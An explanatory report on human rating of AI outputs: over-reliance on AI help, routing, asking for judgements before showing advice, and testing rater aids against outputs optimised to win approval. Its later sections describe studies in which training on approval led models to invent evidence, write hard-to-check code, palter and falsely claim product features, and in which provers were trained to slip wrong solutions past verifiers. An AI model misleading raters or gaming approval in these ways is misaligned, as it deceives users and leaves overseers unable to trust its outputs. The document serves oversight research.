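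## Deciding when raters see AI help

An organisation can have raters judge some outputs alone and others with AI help, and leave the rest to an AI. It can also show raters the help before or after they form their own view. These choices matter because help can make raters repeat more of the AI's mistakes even when their average accuracy stays the same or rises.

### People and AI make different mistakes

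*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether answers to factual questions were true. The study did not measure omissions separately.

Three raters judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of help. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for AI, so Sonnet would probably do better on ordinary work.

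People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always using the correct answer when the two disagreed would have given 78.0% accuracy. In one group of tasks, Sonnet wrongly flagged as deceptive 31 honest reports by an AI trading agent that people judged correctly, while people made the opposite mistake on only two.

Pairing a model with a second AI would have added less than pairing it with people. On the held-out test items, picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini had it would have given 74.9% accuracy. Doing the same with people and one of the models would have given 78.1% to 79.1%, even though people were slightly less accurate than both models.

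### Measuring over-reliance

The first kind of help showed raters Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater.

Raters' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. The table shows the results with the candidate answers, split by whether Sonnet's own answer was right. The percentages in its first row follow from the other two rows.

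| | Share of items | Raters right without help | Raters right with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Without help, raters corrected Sonnet on 34.7% × 36.7% = 12.7% of all items. When they saw the candidate answers, they corrected it on 34.7% × 20.6% = 7.1%. They made 44% fewer corrections, but their overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

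Over-reliance is the drop in accuracy on the items that the AI gets wrong:

over-reliance = accuracy without help − accuracy with help

In this case it is 36.7 − 20.6 = 16.1 percentage points. Raters gained 7.3 points on the items that Sonnet got right, so the overall change is:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

If raters reacted the same way to a better AI, the candidate answers would raise their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 69% of the time, but over-reliance would still be 16.1 points. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy could therefore see an improvement while its raters missed more of the AI's mistakes.

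The subtasks had a similar effect. Raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on those it got right.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the raters could explain part of the gap. Sonnet's advice could also differ from the answers it gave alone. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it advised raters, and the raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points.

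Showing raters several candidate answers did not protect them from a wrong one. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report. All three unaided raters correctly judged the report not deceptive. The other three saw a reason for each answer and all chose "deceptive", but they were less confident than the unaided raters, which suggests that raters can follow advice they doubt.

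Whether raters should see AI help depends on what the rating is for. Sonnet alone was more accurate than raters who saw its candidate answers, but unaided raters caught more of its mistakes than those raters did. An organisation that wants a second opinion on an AI's verdict should therefore first try raters who haven't seen that verdict.

### Choosing whose answer to use

Routing means sending each item to a person or an AI, usually according to how confident the AI is. Routing worked in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues found no average benefit across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate of the human and the AI.

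Sonnet's stated confidence was too weak a guide for deciding when raters should see AI help. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the raters was a weaker guide, at 64%.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had much the same problem. People were right on 49.9% of 952 test items and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 68.9%. The best rule for routing items between them reached 69.3%. On 85 items, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong, but the rule sent only nine of these to people. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%, too high for the rule to pick them out.

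Items can instead be assigned to people or the AI by subject. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as a chatbot fishing for a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into written rules and had an AI use them to assign their own items. Accuracy was about one point lower than with the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A division of work that suits one set of tasks may not suit another, so an organisation should test it on its own outputs.

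An organisation could also send disagreements between raters and Sonnet to an expert. In the data from Shi and colleagues, either the unaided raters or Sonnet, but not both, were right on 28.2% of the items. An expert who settled all of those correctly would raise accuracy to 78.0%. If the raters had seen the candidate answers, the expert could raise it only to 65.3% + 7.1% = 72.4%, because the raters would correctly object to fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. These accuracies are calculated from the results, and real experts would make some mistakes.

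### Splitting a task into parts

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine subtasks. The model answered most of them and passed those where it had low confidence, about a fifth, to people. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers tested this on 122 items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence.

The method seemed to help with questions that required several facts. On 20 such questions, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. But it failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, a chatbot acting as a tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, none of which was about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

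Raters could miss omissions in the same way. For output B, the summary without the liver warning, a model might generate questions about whether two trials found that the drug worked and whether three found that it did not. Both answers would be "yes", but neither question would cover the missing warning. A person should therefore write the main question, such as "Does this summary give a doctor enough information to prescribe the drug safely?", and make sure a rater answers it directly.

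On the same 122 items, showing individual raters two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong. The second gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't count as over-reliance by the measure above, because the raters did no worse than they would have alone. Their accuracy also had less room to fall than that of the raters in the later study, who were right on 36.7% of the AI's mistakes without help.

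### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

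The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people were right about fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

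Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the shortfall remains with generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 newer papers. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, people working with the AI fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. Experiments that gave people and the AI different parts of the work did better, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

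Whether AI or human raters are better at finding a flaw may depend on the type of flaw. Google DeepMind's fact-checking AI judged sentences more accurately than individual raters did, while the AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested missed most planted omissions in clinical notes. An organisation could have an AI check the claims in an output and have people look for missing facts. It should first test both on planted errors and omissions, because people miss many omissions too.

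### Judging before seeing advice

People may rely less on advice if they make up their own minds first. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) links this to anchoring, in which a suggestion tends to influence people who see it before forming their own judgement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the timing of AI help with 199 crowd workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to either decide before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these last three designs and shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove.

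| | No AI | Immediate advice | Decide first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Over-reliance was therefore 41 points with immediate advice and 22 points with the other three designs. Even with those three, workers did much worse than workers without AI on the meals that the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

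These designs could also make workers less accurate when the AI is right. The averages imply that, in those cases, workers were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with the other designs. If that small difference is real, making people think first would lower overall accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty. Each person read witness statements in three cases and saw advice from a fictitious AI, which was wrong in the last case. One group judged each case before seeing the advice and could then revise their verdicts, while the other group saw the advice first.

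In the last case, where the AI's advice was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing it were right in their own judgements, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. But when both groups could then confirm or change the AI's assessment, 43.2% of the people who had judged first ended up right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and this difference was not statistically significant.

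Most of the benefit was therefore in the first answers, and much of it disappeared when people revised them. But first answers were worse in the two cases where the AI was right. Of those who judged first, 35.1% got both cases right before seeing the advice, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the advice before answering. An organisation should keep both answers and have someone review the changes.

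A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with 260 people and cases where the evidence was clearer, found the same effect on people's own judgements. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the advice first.

### An order for giving help

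These results suggest asking raters for their own judgement first and showing them the most leading help late in the process. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the order of the middle steps is an inference.

| Step | What the rater does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge alone | Reads the source and the output, then records a verdict, any flaws and a confidence level | Tested on meals and criminal cases, but not on omissions |
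| 2. Check material facts | Marks each fact on a prepared list as present, weakened or absent | Tested on reports of clinical trials, together with training |
| 3. See evidence | Reads quotations from the source, without an AI verdict | Tested on explicit errors |
| 4. Read critiques | Accepts or rejects each AI-written comment | Tested on summaries and code, but not after the earlier steps |
| 5. Revise with a reason | Keeps or changes the verdict and names the passage that justifies it | Inferred |

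Raters who have to write the list of facts themselves should do so before the first step, when they have not yet seen the output. Raters see critiques after the evidence because critiques point out flaws for them and can include invented ones.

Suppose a rater reads output B and approves it. At the second step, the rater reaches the list's question about liver damage and marks the warning as absent. The evidence display then shows the warning in the review, so the rater can confirm that it matters to a doctor. If a critique also mentions that the summary leaves out the trials' dates, the rater can reject that point as trivial. The final verdict is "flawed", with the missing liver warning as the reason. The record also shows that the list revealed the omission, which helps the organisation decide which steps are worth paying for.

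The written reason matters most when a rater drops a flaw they found without AI help. The rater should have to quote a passage showing that the supposedly missing fact is present, or explain why the intended reader does not need it. It should not be enough to say that the critique did not mention the flaw. The organisation could send all such reversals to a second rater.

The full sequence would be slow, so an organisation might use it only for outputs where a mistake could cause serious harm and for a random sample of the rest.

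### Hidden test items

Raters can start to over-rely on a reliable tool after months of use, so one test before launch is not enough. An organisation that already mixes outputs with planted flaws into normal work can also use them as hidden tests of over-reliance, by showing raters AI help that contains known mistakes about those outputs. None of the studies in this section tried this in everyday rating, but Buçinca and colleagues used the same principle when they made their simulated AI miss the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

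For the drug review, one test item could show raters output B, quotations from all five trials that leave out the liver warning, and a critique that mentions only a missing date. This would test whether raters stop looking for problems when the help includes no serious criticism. Another item could pair a sound summary with a critique describing a flaw that isn't there. The test also needs flawed outputs with correct help, because otherwise a rater who ignored all advice would appear to have no problem.

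A randomly chosen group should judge the same outputs without help. Over-reliance is how much less accurate the helped group is than this group on items where the help is wrong. If each group makes 40 such judgements, the 95% margin of error could be as large as ±22 points. With 400 per group, it is at most about ±7 points if the judgements are independent. An organisation will therefore usually need to combine results from many raters to measure over-reliance well.

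With first verdicts recorded, the organisation can also count how many right answers become wrong after wrong help. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before the wrong advice and 32 were right after it, a net loss of about a third. Recording the verdict after each step would show which step causes the loss. If raters keep their right answers after seeing the evidence but abandon them after reading the critiques, the organisation can keep the evidence and change or remove the critiques.

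## Testing the aids against outputs optimised to persuade

Researchers tested most of the aids described so far on outputs that nobody had optimised to get past a rater. But developers also use ratings to train models, and training rewards whatever raters approve. If raters don't notice missing warnings, training doesn't penalise a model for leaving them out. An aid that works on today's outputs could therefore work less well once developers have trained a model on raters' approval.

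### Three ways to test an aid

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether AI-written critiques help its raters judge drug summaries. It can run three tests, which differ in where the summaries come from.

A test on ordinary outputs uses summaries from a model as it stands. Raters judge some with critiques and some without.

To test critiques on outputs optimised against unaided raters, developers train a model to write summaries that raters approve of without critiques, or select summaries that such raters approve of. The model might omit the liver warning because raters never objected to its absence. Raters in the test then receive critiques, which were not used in training.

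In a test on outputs optimised against aided raters, the model is trained to win approval from raters who, like those in the test, have the critiques. If the critic catches wrong percentages but overlooks missing trials, training will favour summaries like output C over those like output A. This test is the closest to what happens when a developer adopts an aid, because ratings made with the aid become training data.

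Nearly all the experiments in the earlier sections used ordinary outputs or outputs with planted flaws. In a partial exception, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write summaries intended to mislead raters, but no model was trained on raters' reactions to those summaries.

### What training on approval did to unaided raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge optimised outputs without an aid. Their results provide a baseline for testing aids on outputs optimised against unaided raters.

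Their reading task used Pang and colleagues' questions, each with two possible answers. A model chose an answer and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the story. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

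Live ratings are too slow and expensive for this kind of training, so the researchers used stand-ins. For one version of the reading task, they trained a reward model on people's judgements of arguments about such questions. For the other, they trained it on choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In the programming task, the stand-in approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot had shown that raters relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with raters' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

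Training raised raters' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows the false-approval rate, the share of incorrect outputs that raters approved. Wen and colleagues did not test a rater aid, so the last column is hypothetical.

| Task and source of approval | Before training | After training | After training, if an aid cut the rate by a third |
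|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 43.4% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% | 46.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.9% |

In all three cases, the aid would only return false approval to roughly its level among unaided raters before the training. An organisation that introduced the aid and the training together would see almost no change in false approval, and might wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

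A cut of a third may also be optimistic, since critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment cut the share of intended flaws that raters missed by only a quarter. The same cut would reduce 65.1% to about 49%, still well above the original 41.0%.

Raters did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

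Raters became less accurate, not just more lenient. On the reading task with Chatbot Arena choices, the share of mistaken judgements rose from 40.8% before training to 48.2% after it. About half the answers were right both before and after training, so if raters had simply approved more right and wrong answers alike, the added correct judgements and the added mistakes would have roughly cancelled out. The share of mistaken judgements also rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in the other reading set-up, which is worse than guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming.

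Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The trained model was also better at picking real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, which removes the clue that most often led workers in Si and colleagues' experiment to overrule a wrong explanation.

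The trained programming model wrote denser code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. An aid that suggested harder tests might have exposed the program's errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of a wrong output in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but was little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. An aid for raters can likewise work on flaws that people introduce deliberately but fail on flaws that arise from training.

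### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training set-up probably inflated these results. In the reading task, the software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded correct. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

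Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B. They then repeated the training with a newer model, the full stories and other changes, such as letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

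The replication covered one of the three set-ups and did not include human raters. We therefore don't know whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. For programming, the researchers found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on raters. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

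Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model trained on judgements of arguments because they wanted to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They still consider the result unintended deception, but acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as that. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither the shortened stories nor the missing source.

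The critique weakens the experiment as evidence of how misleading models become under ordinary training. It does not change the finding that people who had the story open accepted many more of these wrong answers, so such outputs would still be a good test for an aid, however they were produced.

The dispute also matters for omissions, because a reward model that isn't given the source, like a rater who reads only the summary, can't penalise output B for leaving out the liver warning. In the replication, accuracy improved when the reward model and the model in training were both given the full story. Aids that direct raters to the source could therefore improve the rewards used in training as well as help raters catch more problems. But because both models received the story, we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from better rewards.

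### True statements that mislead

Wen and colleagues did not count omissions or selective evidence separately. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, which is close to both. An assistant palters, for example, when it mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risk.

The main experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an AI assistant had information about the products, while the customer could see only the prices. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training on feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. Paltering increased by 57.8% and unsupported claims by 55.6%.

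Explicit errors increased too. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it had the feature in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it made that claim in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%.

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each tactic reduced the value people got from their purchases, holding the other tactics constant. The loss from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it on the paper's scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed about the same (0.58 and 0.53). Paltering was therefore the most harmful tactic after training, and an aid that only checks whether each sentence is true would miss it.

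These measurements depend on labels that are hard to apply. OpenAI's o3-mini model labelled the responses and matched the majority of human labellers 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The increase in paltering was also much smaller on two other sets of questions, at 7.9% and 4.1%.

The training seems to have affected what the models told customers more than their ability to identify the facts. Their multiple-choice answers, which the researchers used to estimate the models' beliefs, predicted their claims less well after training. A rater might therefore recover a hidden fact by asking the model a closed question, such as "Can this drug damage the liver?" But if developers trained the model on the approval of raters who asked such questions, it could learn to give misleading answers to those as well.

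Raters' own knowledge offers limited protection against persuasive falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models persuaded people with low confidence equally well whether the claim was true or false. They were less persuasive when they argued for a falsehood to people already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right.

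Models also seemed to gain a smaller advantage from arguing for the truth than human persuaders did. This could mean that the advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive, or that models argue best for positions they are biased towards. These experiments measured persuasion but did not test whether an aid could counter it.

### Persuasive advisers and persuasive debaters

Debate has come closer to being tested on outputs optimised against aided raters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with advice from a single adviser. The setup was much like that of Michael and colleagues, with human judges who could not see the story, but AI models made all the arguments.

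To make the arguments more persuasive, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each and predicted which one a judge would find most convincing. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with one adviser. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

These figures alone don't show what selecting for persuasiveness did, because the researchers selected arguments for both debates and single advisers. The clearest evidence comes from AI judges, which became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, because selection helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. With debate, AI judges became more accurate, because selection gave the side with the right answer a larger advantage.

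The evidence for human judges is weaker. In a smaller experiment, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as single advisers, and people judging their debates were less accurate. This fits the pattern for AI judges, but the models' ability and the questions also differed. Across several experiments with GPT-4 models, people judging debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, whether the researchers had picked each argument from 16 versions, picked it from four, or made no selection. Selection therefore did no obvious harm to these judges, but the experiments don't establish that it helped.

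Khan and colleagues also examined why judges chose wrong answers. In 74% of the mistakes with one adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get key evidence from it. In 67% of the mistakes after debates, the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Judges erred in 22% of sessions with one adviser and 12% of debates, so these problems contributed to mistakes in about 16% of all sessions with one adviser and 8% of all debates. These shares are close to those in Michael and colleagues' experiment, so an opponent seems to offer similar protection when a model has selected the arguments for their persuasiveness.

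This only partly tested optimisation against aided raters. Choosing among 16 versions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training, and an AI made the choices. Khan and colleagues found signs that different things persuade people and AI judges, so selecting by human approval could have exposed different weaknesses.

Both sides of the debate also had the same help. Liu and colleagues' experiment with misleading rewrites suggests that a debate may offer less protection if a developer optimises the model defending an output but not the model opposing it.

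### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to make the outputs easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately.

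The researchers instead trained two models in turn. A small model, the verifier, learns to score solutions by how likely they are to be correct. A larger model, the prover, then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that score highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that score highly. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution, so it gets better at catching mistakes, and the prover has to make subtler ones.

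In the main experiment, contractors made 15,983 judgements. They judged helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct more often. But making them easier to check meant they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

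People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds. However, this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

None of these raters had an aid, and the prover was trained against a model rather than for human approval. The benefit may also be limited to explicit errors. A good maths solution contains every step a rater needs to check, but a drug summary can be easy to check and still omit the liver warning. The verifier would discourage omissions only if it had access to the review and counted missing facts as mistakes.

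Kirchner and colleagues ran a version of the aided-rater test with models in place of people. They froze each verifier, trained new provers to fool it, and counted the training steps this took. Verifiers from later rounds were generally harder to fool. After the first round, no prover fooled a verifier one hundredth of its size within 8,000 steps. Some provers could still fool verifiers a thousandth of their size until the last of the five rounds.

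### How to test an aid on outputs optimised against it

None of the studies in this section optimised outputs to win the approval of people using an aid and then measured what those people missed. They therefore don't show how much of the benefit of critiques, evidence displays or lists of facts would remain after such optimisation. An organisation could measure this in four steps.

1. **Freeze the aid.** The critic, its instructions and the display must stay the same throughout the test.
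2. **Predict aided approval.** Raters use the aid to judge ordinary outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their verdicts. The reward model needs both the source and the aid's comments. On new outputs, it should agree with a rater about as well as another rater does.
3. **Optimise the outputs.** Developers train a model to win the predicted approval, or generate many outputs and keep the ones with the highest predicted approval. They make a comparison set in the same way, using the approval of unaided raters.
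4. **Measure again.** New raters judge ordinary outputs and both optimised sets, some with the aid and some without. Experts who have read the sources count explicit errors, omissions and cases of selective evidence separately.

Selecting outputs is much cheaper than training a model. For example, an organisation could generate 16 summaries of each of 200 sources and have the reward model pick the best summary of each. Raters would then judge those 200 and another 200 picked at random. Judging all 3,200 would take about 600 hours at 11.4 minutes each, the time clinicians took to review and edit medical summaries in Bedi and colleagues' study.

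Counting each kind of flaw separately matters because optimisation can change the mix of flaws. In the invented example below, each flawed output has one flaw, and the aided raters miss 10% of explicit errors and 80% of omissions, whatever the mix.

| Per 100 outputs | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an explicit error | 60 | 10 |
| Explicit errors that raters miss | 6 | 1 |
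| Outputs with an omission | 20 | 50 |
| Omissions that raters miss | 16 | 40 |
| False-approval rate | 22/80 = 28% | 41/60 = 68% |

The aid catches each kind of flaw as well as before, and fewer outputs are flawed. Yet raters approve almost twice as many flawed outputs, because most of the remaining flaws are the kind they tend to miss. A test with a fixed set of planted flaws would not show this.

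The organisation should also measure false alarms on sound outputs and count the flawed outputs. If the aid works well, the easiest way for a model to win approval may be to write better summaries, as happened when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories.

With 250 flawed outputs per group, each judged once, the 95% margin of error on a difference in false-approval rates is about ±9 percentage points. This sample is large enough to detect an increase like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not a small one. The organisation could also repeat the selection with 4, 16 and 64 candidates per source to see how quickly false approval rises.

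If the test reveals a weakness in the aid, such as failing to catch the omission of unfavourable trials, the organisation can add a check for it. It then needs to freeze the new version and optimise against it again, because the next model's outputs may get approved by leaving out something else.
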